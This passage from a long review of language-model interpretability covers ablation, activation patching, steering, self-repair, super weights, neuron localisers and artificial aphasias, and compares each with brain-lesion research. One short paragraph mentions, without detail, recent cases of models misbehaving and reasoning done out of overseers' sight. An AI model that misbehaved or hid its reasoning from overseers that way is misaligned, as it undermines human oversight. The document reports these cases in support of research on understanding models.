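| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, and reading them at one second each would take more than three days. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a complete explanation would get longer as models grew. Explaining one behaviour takes far fewer neurons, such as the 200 for verb agreement, because it involves only the difference between two possible words, not the whole prediction.

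The post also questions Goodfire's choice of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. Counting its neurons, they kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether the same is true of Goodfire's model.

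Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into parts, but now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Its reasons include recent cases of models misbehaving and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down.

### From legible neurons to behaviour

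Knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how neurons produce a behaviour together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search of Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together. Shilov, Fel and colleagues, most of them also at Goodfire, estimated which neurons most influenced the next word for each of ten million prompts. They then grouped neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than expected by chance.

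Each group was tested on new prompts. A group passed if switching it off clearly changed the prediction but switching off nearly all the other neurons in the same layers did not. For 10.3% of prompts, at least one group of up to 128 neurons passed in at least one layer, compared with 3% for randomly assembled groups. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that passed across 12 or more of the model's 32 layers.

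Most of what the groups did was simple. A language model sorted groups into types, and common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 31% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained. Suppressing particular words accounted for 20%, formatting for 19% and grammar for 15%. Looking up information and calculating accounted for only 3%. The method may have missed more complex behaviour because it considered only the last token of each prompt, and a calculation such as 2 + 5 may involve neurons that process earlier tokens.

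One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Without them, it continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Shilov and colleagues switched off all the other neurons in the same six layers, apart from four that are active on almost any text, and tried every combination of the six. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's predictions are unchanged and rises as they change more.

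| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when the others are removed, yet removing only that neuron changes almost nothing. Switching off one neuron at a time would miss all six, as with the backup neurons in Network C. Other groups are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

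## What does it show when a part is switched off or forced on?

If a researcher switched off the six neurons that produce a vowel after "an" one at a time, each would look unimportant. Neuropsychologists have drawn conclusions from damaged brains for almost 200 years and have learned a lot about when such conclusions fail.

### From damage to function

The basic argument is that if a system can no longer do A after losing part P, then P serves A. This follows only if the lesion changed nothing except P, the system can still do other things, and A isn't just the first ability to suffer from any damage. The reverse argument, that P doesn't serve A because A survived the loss of P, also requires that nothing else could take over from P.

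*Methods matter*, by Bell and Bultitude, describes the classic pattern of evidence, a *dissociation*, in which a lesion impairs ability A but not ability B. This may happen only because A is harder than B. If A needs 90 of a network's 100 interchangeable neurons and B needs only 50, removing any 20 neurons stops A and spares B, even though no neuron is specific to A.

In a *double dissociation*, a second lesion elsewhere impairs B but not A. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because if A were just the more fragile ability, any lesion that impaired B would also impair A. Many neuropsychologists went further and took double dissociations as evidence that A and B have separate modules.

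Crossed deficits do not prove that a network has separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 study in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced such deficits in a network without separate modules. Plaut analysed the result in detail in 1995. The network read words through their meaning. Damage to one set of connections mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and severe damage to another mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, although the network used both sets to read every word.

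Suppose, for example, that the network reads a word correctly if the word receives a total signal of at least 5. Pathway 1 supplies 3 to concrete words and 5 to abstract ones, and pathway 2 supplies 5 to concrete words and 3 to abstract ones. Without pathway 1, concrete words still receive 5, but abstract words receive only 3, so the network misreads them. Without pathway 2, it misreads the concrete words instead. So a double dissociation shows that two abilities depend on two parts to different degrees, but both parts may still serve both abilities.

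Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have very different effects, depending on which connections they happened to remove. Two striking cases may therefore be extremes that arose by chance.

### What to put in the part's place

In an artificial network, switching off a part means overwriting its activation, and the researcher has to choose the new value. Suppose half of all sentences have plural subjects, and a neuron's activation is 12 when the subject is plural and 10 when it is singular. Later neurons subtract 11, which gives a signal of 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The table shows the options for a sentence with a plural subject.

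| Intervention | New activation | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 |
| Zero ablation: write zero | 0 | −11 |
| Mean ablation: write the average over many inputs | 11 | 0 |
| Resample ablation: copy the activation from a random input | 10 or 12 | −1 or 1 |
| Activation patching: copy it from a matched singular sentence | 10 | −1 |

Zero ablation here replaces the information about number with a signal eleven times as strong as a real singular subject would give, rather than removing that information. On a sentence with a singular subject, the same ablation makes the model more confident of the right answer.

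Mean ablation works well in this example, but the mean can be a value that never occurs. For instance, the average of the points on a circle is its centre, which is not on the circle. Resample ablation uses only values that do occur, but they may conflict with the rest of the sentence, and the result depends on which input supplied them.

In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The key" and "The keys", and copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the model then predicts "is" instead of "are", that activation carried information about grammatical number. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that researchers have to devise matched inputs for each task, which is hard or impossible for some behaviours.

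Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these interventions on one scale. If *a* is the part's activation on an input, *a*′ its activation on a partner input with the opposite answer, *m* the midpoint of the two and *v* the value that the researcher writes, the dose is

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*)

A dose of 1 leaves the part as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and −1 swaps them. In the example, zero ablation is a dose of −11 for plural subjects and +11 for singular ones. So two studies that both report "ablating" a neuron may have done very different things to it.

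### Removing and adding directions

Researchers can also lesion a direction. Let **h** be a vector of activations and **v** a direction of length 1. The dot product **h**·**v**, the sum of the products of matching numbers, measures how far **h** extends along **v**. The lesion replaces **h** with

**h** − (**h**·**v**)**v**

For example, if **h** is (2, 1) and **v** is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2. Subtracting 2**v** leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with **v** is 0.

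Removing a direction in this way is a form of zero ablation, so it has the same problem if the network's neutral value isn't zero. It can also damage other features. In the earlier example of superposition, the directions for French, dogs and code were 120° apart. Removing the French direction shortens the vector for dogs from (−½, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), so the reading for dogs falls from 1 to 0.75. Brain surgeons face a similar problem, since removing tissue by suction can cut nerve fibres that pass through it.

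To force a part on, the researcher adds a multiple of **v** to the activations. Interpretability researchers call this *steering*. In the example, adding 3**v** to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the dot product from 2 to 5. A common way to find **v** is to subtract the network's average activations on one set of texts from its average on another.

Neuroscientists can force neurons on with electrical stimulation. Salzman, Britten and Newsome reported in 1990 that, in the experiment with flickering dots described earlier, stimulating neurons tuned to one direction of motion made monkeys choose that direction more often. This shows that such activity can influence the decision, but not that the decision normally depends on it, because strong enough stimulation may work through parts that ordinary activity never reaches.

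The strength of an added direction matters for the same reason. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding directions at strengths from 0.1 to 4 times the typical length of the activation vector, and using the smallest strength that had the intended effect. At a strength of 4, the added vector is much larger than the activation it is meant to adjust.

### When another part can do the job

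Redundancy hides a part's role even when the lesion removes only that part. The table shows two imaginary systems, each with parts X and Y. In the first, either part alone is enough to produce the ability. In the second, Y blocks the ability unless X suppresses Y.

| Parts left on | Either part is enough | Y blocks unless X is on |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Works | Works |
| Only X | Works | Works |
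| Only Y | Works | Fails |
| Neither | Fails | Works |

In the first system, neither lesion alone has any effect, as with the backup neurons in Network C. In the second, removing X makes the system fail, and then removing Y restores it. Neuroscientists call this recovery the *Sprague effect*. In 1966, James Sprague reported that cats which had lost sight on one side after damage to the cortex regained some of it after a second lesion, in the midbrain. Someone who saw only the effect of the first lesion would have thought the missing cortex was necessary for sight on that side.

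The *Shapley value*, from game theory, takes all the combinations into account. Every part is off at first, and the parts are then switched on one at a time. A part's Shapley value is the change in performance when it is switched on, averaged over all possible orders. In the first system, whichever part comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of ½. In the second, X has a value of ½ and Y has a value of −½, although lesioning Y alone did not change performance.

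Neuroscientists compared the two approaches on a small network that plays the arcade game *Space Invaders*. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. The researchers lesioned each neuron and connection separately, then estimated Shapley values from many combinations of lesions.

In the single lesions, removing one neuron with all 11 of its connections hardly changed the score, but cutting just its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This neuron had the highest Shapley value in the network, and a connection to it from another neuron had a negative value. The lesion results probably differ because the incoming connection does harm when the self-connection is missing. Removing the whole neuron removes both connections, as in the second imaginary system.

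Larger networks have too many combinations of parts to test, so researchers estimate Shapley values from a random sample. When parts are switched on in a random order, on average half of the others are still off when a given part is switched on. A language model in that state may not produce usable text, and the Shapley value would then mostly describe what the part does in a broken model.

### Compensation without learning

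After a brain injury, other areas can take over lost functions as their connections change over days or months. An artificial network's weights stay fixed during a lesion experiment, but its later layers can still compensate because the lesion changes their input.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured two effects on the score of the model's top answer. The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the score. The *total effect* is how much the score changes when later layers can respond to the replacement.

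The total effect of a lesion was often smaller than its direct effect, even though a lesion should also harm the layers that depend on the missing one. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. For lesions in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

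Some of the recovery came instead from several late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer but lowered it less after the lesion. To see why this looks like repair, suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a score and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 rather than 1.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. They define *self-repair* as the drop in the right token's score expected from the head's direct effect, minus the actual drop. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to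 token. Sometimes removing a head raised the score.

Part of this repair occurs because a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the vector's length before it calculates its scores. Suppose the vector is (4, 3), where the first number favours the right answer, and one head supplied 2 of the 4. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, turns the first number into 0.8. Without the head, the vector is (2, 3) with a length of 3.6, and the first number becomes 0.55. Dividing by 5 would have given 0.4. The smaller divisor therefore offsets about two-fifths of the loss, without any other part changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, and describe the figure as a rough indication.

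They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one simple explanation. Ahmad and colleagues propose one. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the judgement. The researchers varied the dose of these core neurons and measured how much other parts further along supported the judgement. A backup that switches on when the core fails should stay at its resting level until the dose passes some threshold. A part that always opposes the core should respond in proportion, giving a straight line:

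support = *c* + *γλ*

Here *c* is what the part contributes independently of the core, and *γ* is how strongly it responds to the core. For a part with *c* = 0.5 and *γ* = −1.5, the support is −1 in the intact model (*λ* = 1) and +0.5 once the core's signal is gone (*λ* = 0). The part follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the lost signal.

Of the 81 parts that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 by opposing the core and 16 by reinforcing it. The fitted lines also predicted the results at intermediate doses not used in the fitting. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure, which is a share of a head's direct effect on ordinary text.

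The evidence for these standing counterweights is good, but most of it comes from one task. Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The linear relationships hold only for doses between −1 and 1.

Other evidence suggests that opposition between parts is normal. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream in intact models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In five of seven model families, each layer partly cancelled the one before, with an average similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger over time. When the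 researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

If this is right, self-repair is less mysterious. McGrath and colleagues had wondered why a model would have a defence against damage that it never suffers in use, but counterweights don't need to be a defence, since they also operate when nothing is missing. Self-repair is still a practical problem, because a part can make a large contribution and have only a small total effect. Rushing and Nanda think this matters less to someone who only wants to know which parts belong to a circuit, since the most important parts usually stand out even after partial repair.

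### States the network has never been in

A lesion can also exaggerate a part's importance. Roll and colleagues note a concern that Hase and colleagues raised in 2021 about explaining a model by removing some of its input. Removal creates situations unlike any in training, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works. The same applies to removing internal parts.

Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the part carried. *Spoofing* is the harm caused by false or contradictory information in the replacement value, such as the signal of −11 in the example above. Only deletion is evidence that the network needed the part.

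*Optimal ablation* reduces spoofing by replacing the part's activation with the constant that does the least harm on average, which is found by gradual adjustment, as in training. A constant can't carry information about the particular input, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

The test used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured by the other three methods came from spoofing.

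Optimal ablation can lead to the opposite mistake if the test inputs are too similar. Suppose nine out of ten test sentences have plural subjects. Replacing the activation of the neuron for grammatical number with a constant close to 12 then does little harm on most of them, so the neuron looks unimportant. The test set needs a balance of cases in which the part should matter.

Sudden lesions in animals cause similar problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Otchy and colleagues on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song. Permanent damage to the same region also disrupted the song, but the song soon recovered. The sudden loss of activity in that region had upset downstream circuits, which could produce the song without it once they had settled.

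Bell and Bultitude report that permanent damage to a brain area that helps control eye movements made people worse at suppressing those movements, whereas temporarily disrupting the same area with magnetic pulses made them better at it. A lesion in a trained network resembles the temporary disruption, because the rest of the network has not adjusted to the loss. A researcher would have to retrain the network after the lesion to find out whether it could work without the missing part.

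### Parts whose loss ruins everything

Yu, Wang and colleagues report in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that a single weight can be essential to a language model. They set one of the billions of weights in Llama-7B to zero and compared this with removing 7,000 of its other largest weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A model with a perplexity of 6 does as badly as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

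| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| The one "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its main activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight helps produce one enormous activation early in the network, which persists through the later layers whatever the prompt. Restoring that activation after removing the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways.

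After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%. Removing the weight makes the model favour common words such as "the" almost everywhere, so testing only sentences like this one could wrongly suggest that the weight stores opposites.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In five other models, removing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect, so size is a poor guide to which weights are essential.

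*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) reports isolated, unusually large weights, which it calls super weights, in eight models. One had appeared in the small model Pythia-70m by training step 5,000. Without switching these weights off, we can't tell whether the models depend on them.

Some tests can miss severe damage to a model. In OLMo-7B, removing the super weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, yet accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that can no longer write can apparently still choose the likeliest of four given answers.

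Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for small sets of neurons whose removal makes the model collapse. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when they added noise to the input, then switched them off one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model collapsed. In several models, switching off three neurons was enough. However, they use "neuron" much more broadly than usual, and count over 1.1 billion in a model with 72 billion parameters.

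A model's performance can collapse abruptly as critical neurons are switched off. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one critical neuron switched off, 46% with two and 0.0005% with three. A study that stopped at two would have missed the collapse, because the model still answered correctly.

The number of critical neurons varies between models. According to *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), switching off five neurons is enough to ruin the output of LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that answers questions about images, while InstructBLIP, a similar model, withstands the loss of more than a thousand.

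### What a sound lesion study needs

A good comparison lesion resembles the main one in everything except the property of interest. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies small language models that learn to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. It compares lesions of attention heads that came to attend to the clarifying word as the model improved with lesions of heads in the same layer that did not. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* compares directions with random ones of the same length. Random choices can be too easy a comparison, because a random neuron may hardly be active on the test inputs. The 7,000 large weights in Llama-7B were a harder comparison because some were larger than the super weight.

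Testing several abilities helps distinguish a specific deficit from a general collapse. The tests should be about equally hard for the intact model, or the study should look for a double dissociation. At least one test should require the model to write freely, because of what happened with OLMo-7B.

Varying the severity of a lesion shows whether its effect grows steadily or appears suddenly. Roll and colleagues set a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one component to zero, and compared components only at the same layer and severity in the same model. Replacing the weights with their averages gave similar results, so the choice of zero is less likely to explain the effects. Most of their models had about 1 billion parameters. In one with 7 billion, lesions in a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, but damage to several layers at once did.

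That last result is a reason to include joint lesions. Hu and colleagues describe an example in which mice had to remember a planned movement through a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Apparently either side could restore the other, which one-sided lesions alone could not have shown.

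These controls can show that a part matters for a particular ability, but not what the part does. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Establishing the role takes a more severe test, like the one that distinguished Network A from Network B.

A further check is to switch the removed parts back on. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a search for sets of attention heads whose joint removal causes a chosen fault. The search then restores heads and keeps in the set only those whose return would make the fault disappear. This excludes heads that were in the set only because of the order of the search.

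Restoring the original part gives stronger evidence of what it does than repairing the damage in some other way. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch to compensate. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance, but it worked differently from the original weight. Its success therefore shows that the model can work without that weight, but gives little evidence of what the weight did.

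## Do language models have regions for particular abilities?

In most of the lesion studies described so far, researchers chose a part of a network and measured what changed without it. Neuroscientists often start with an ability instead, such as understanding sentences. They look for the brain regions that respond most when people use that ability, and then study those regions. Several groups have tried this with language models.

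### Localisers

The location of the brain's language areas varies slightly from person to person, so a standard map of the brain is a poor guide to any one person. A *functional localiser* is a short experiment that finds these areas in each individual. The person reads sentences and strings of non-words such as "pront" and "blay" while a scanner measures blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers select the voxels that respond much more to the sentences, then use new data to test what else activates them. They need new data because the selected voxels would show a difference in the original data even if it had arisen by chance.

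A localiser's result depends on the conditions it compares. Sentences contain real words, follow grammatical rules and have meaning, while non-word strings have none of these properties. A voxel that responds more strongly to sentences may be responding to any of the three.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this localiser to 18 language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every block. They call each entry in the residual stream after a block a "unit", although it is not a neuron. A model with 32 blocks and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers therefore has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by how reliably each was more active for sentences than for non-words, and defined the model's language network as the top 0.125%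 to 1%, or 164 to 1,311 units in this example.

The chosen units also responded more strongly to sentences in a new set of stimuli, and less to arithmetic and computer code. The team then switched them off in ten models. Removing 0.125% of a model's units this way lowered scores on language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of units were removed at random.

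The lesions show that these units matter, but not that they are specific to language. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't show this pattern, because a model without its language units can't understand questions asked in words. An article by Peterse (2025) for the university EPFL quotes Martin Schrimpf, one of the project's supervisors, as saying that such a model "could probably still work well on everything else", but the team had not tested this, and it is hard to see how anyone could with a model that receives only text.

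The output "Foolfoolfool" also looks like the general collapse that follows the loss of a super weight. Comparing against units with equally large activations but no preference for sentences would be a stricter test than comparing against random units.

### Reasoning and social understanding

The same team tried two more localisers from brain research. One compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find areas that respond to many kinds of mental effort. The other compares ten stories about people with false beliefs to ten about outdated photographs or maps, which also misrepresent the world but without involving a mind.

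The results varied from model to model. Only three of ten models did worse on hard mathematical problems with their arithmetic units switched off than with random units switched off. The false-belief units passed a similar test in four models.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units*, repeated the test on 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They compared the 1% of units with the highest activations with the lowest 1% and with random sets. Removing the most active units did no more damage than removing the others, so the small size of the earlier models can't be the whole explanation. On one set of mathematical problems, removing the least active units did the most damage. Units selected with the arithmetic localiser even mattered more for understanding false beliefs than those selected with the false-belief localiser.

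One possible reason is that entries in the residual stream can be negative, so the lowest activation may be a large negative number that influences later layers as much as a large positive one. A more general problem is that a localiser selects units by how they respond rather than by how they affect the output.

### Choosing neurons by their effect

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by selecting neurons for their estimated effect on the answer. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave each feed-forward neuron a score:

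attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × effect of the activation on the answer

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after "The key" and 1 after "The keys", and raising it by 1 would raise the score of "is" relative to "are" by 0.5. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron whose activation differs greatly between the two phrases but has no effect on the relative scores of the verbs has an attribution of 0, although a localiser might select it.

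The study covered 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning. For each task, the researchers took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions, replaced their activations with those from the altered problem, and measured the effect on all the other tasks.

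| Source of the neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that large language models have specialised sets of neurons. Lesioning the neurons chosen on one task also affected other tasks of the same kind, but mostly spared the other three abilities. After a language lesion, the models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. They wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions after a physical-reasoning lesion.

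The sets are less clearly divided by kind of task than the table suggests. Two tasks of the same kind shared, on average, 12.9% of all the neurons selected for either. If the two sets are the same size, about 23% of each is also in the other, so most of the important neurons still differ from task to task. For tasks of different kinds, about 6% of each set is shared, which is small but almost 60 times the overlap expected if 0.1% of neurons were chosen at random for each task.

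Part of the overlap may also come from the answers. Arithmetic problems end in numbers and many of the social problems end in words for emotions, so neurons that promote such words would count as shared regardless of the reasoning behind the answers. Han and colleagues found that similar wording in the prompts did not fully explain the overlap. GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else.

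These results may not contradict the earlier finding that a model can't do anything without its language units, because the two studies mean different things by "language". Five of the eight language tasks in the newer study concern agreement, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues applied a localiser to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different kinds of agreement depend on the same units (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*). A model can lose its neurons for agreement and still understand a question. The earlier study compared sentences with non-words, which may select any units needed for reading.

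### Artificial aphasias

Other researchers try to reproduce *aphasia* in language models. Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. People with *Broca's aphasia* speak haltingly and leave out much of the grammar, but understand fairly well. People with *Wernicke's aphasia* speak fluently but make little sense.

Researchers were imitating such disorders in networks long before language models existed. In *Lesioning an attractor network* (1991), Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a small network they had trained to map a word's letters to its meaning. The network then made errors like those of people with deep dyslexia, who may read a word as another with a related meaning. Damage to almost any part of the network had this effect, so a recognisable syndrome doesn't have to come from damage in a particular place.

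Roll and colleagues carried out the broadest survey of this kind in language models. They damaged seven tables of weights, four in the attention layers and three in the feed-forward layers, at every depth in five models with about 1 billion parameters. They prompted the models to describe a scene, repeat a phrase or show that they understood a word. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms of aphasia. The team scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a database of speech by people with and without aphasia, in the same way.

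Attention and feed-forward lesions caused symptoms about equally often, in 56.8% and 59.4% of answers, but the types of symptoms differed. Feed-forward lesions led to more unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, and attention lesions to relatively more false starts and errors resembling mispronunciation. This contrast appeared in all three model families, but it was small. For example, the rate of unclear meaning after feed-forward lesions was only about two percentage points above the average for all lesions.

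The difference between models and people was much larger.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller sample labelled by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted the definition of a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. Some of the repetition may have occurred because the models always generated the most likely next token, a method that tends to produce loops. When the researchers used another method, the pattern of which symptoms occurred together changed.

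Symptoms also depend on the model's size and training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, damaging a single layer had no detectable effect. Larger models usually have more layers, so each contributes a smaller share and the others can make up for more of the loss. Damaging 25% of the weights in one feed-forward table across several layers, however, caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, while the same damage to an attention table caused them in only 2%. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, versions trained to follow instructions had 81% fewer symptoms than the originals.

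Testing only single layers in a large model might therefore miss any vulnerable parts. But the evidence on the effect of model size is limited, because researchers tested far fewer lesions in the larger models.

### Why other studies find human-like patterns

Several studies report that damaged language models resemble patients with particular types of aphasia. Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from how they score the damaged models' output and what they compare it with.

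Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, lesioned a Chinese model that can describe pictures. They removed the most important 1% of weights from each of its 224 tables of weights in turn. After each lesion, they asked the model to describe a drawing used in clinics and measured which group of patients had described it in the most similar words. The description was closest to those of patients with Broca's aphasia for 16 tables, Wernicke's aphasia for five, and global aphasia, in which people lose most of their language, for three.

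A model's output may be very different even from the type of aphasia it most resembles. When the researchers lesioned whole layers or attention heads, the output was closest to Wernicke's aphasia, but the average score for shared words was only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 for global aphasia. Some of the output classified as global aphasia consisted of random symbols such as "t-000}", which a patient would not say. These text-generation failures were classified as aphasia because the scoring method had no other category for them.

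In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) further trained copies of two models on speech by people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and recorded which parts contributed most to this learning. They then damaged the top 2% of those parts in the original models. The models' scores on a standard clinical test fell more systematically than after random lesions of the same size.

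This comparison is better because it shows that the choice of parts mattered. But the main score measures the severity of an aphasia, not its type, so a low score could occur with Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or neither. Also, the parts that change most when a model learns to imitate patients may not be the parts whose loss would make it speak like them.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared language models with patients' brain damage. Of the 410 stroke patients in their database, 214 had usable data for naming pictures and 184 for completing sentences. The researchers used these patients' data to build a statistical model that predicts damage in 24 brain areas from the kinds of errors a person makes. It explained at most 26% of the variation in damage in any area.

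The team then added random noise to one layer at a time in a language model with 13 billion parameters, recorded its errors and predicted the brain damage that would accompany such errors in a patient. They compared this prediction with the real damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and in five patients chosen at random. The prediction matched the similar patients better in 67.1% of naming conditions and 68.3% of sentence conditions, but the average improvement in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

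This test would probably succeed even without a language model. Suppose patients who confuse related words usually have damage in area V, and patients who confuse similar sounds have damage in area D. Someone could invent a list of errors in which most words are confused with related ones. The statistical model would predict damage in V, and the five patients with the most similar errors would mostly have damage there, so they would match the prediction better than random patients. The result therefore confirms that errors are related to brain damage in people, but it is weak evidence about how the language model works. Invented lists of errors would have been a more informative baseline than random patients.

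Fridriksson and colleagues say that their result doesn't imply a shared mechanism, and they found that the language model confused sounds much less often than patients do. They had also excluded conditions in which the model made almost no errors, hardly answered or made almost only one kind of error. Damage to a single layer caused many errors in this model, although it is larger than the model in which Roll and colleagues found no such effect. The type of lesion may explain the difference, because strong noise may send more false signals to later layers than zeroed weights do.

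### Searching for a deficit

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* starts with a language deficit and searches for a lesion that produces it. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They also included 259 examples of broken model output so that the classifier could distinguish aphasia from scrambled text.

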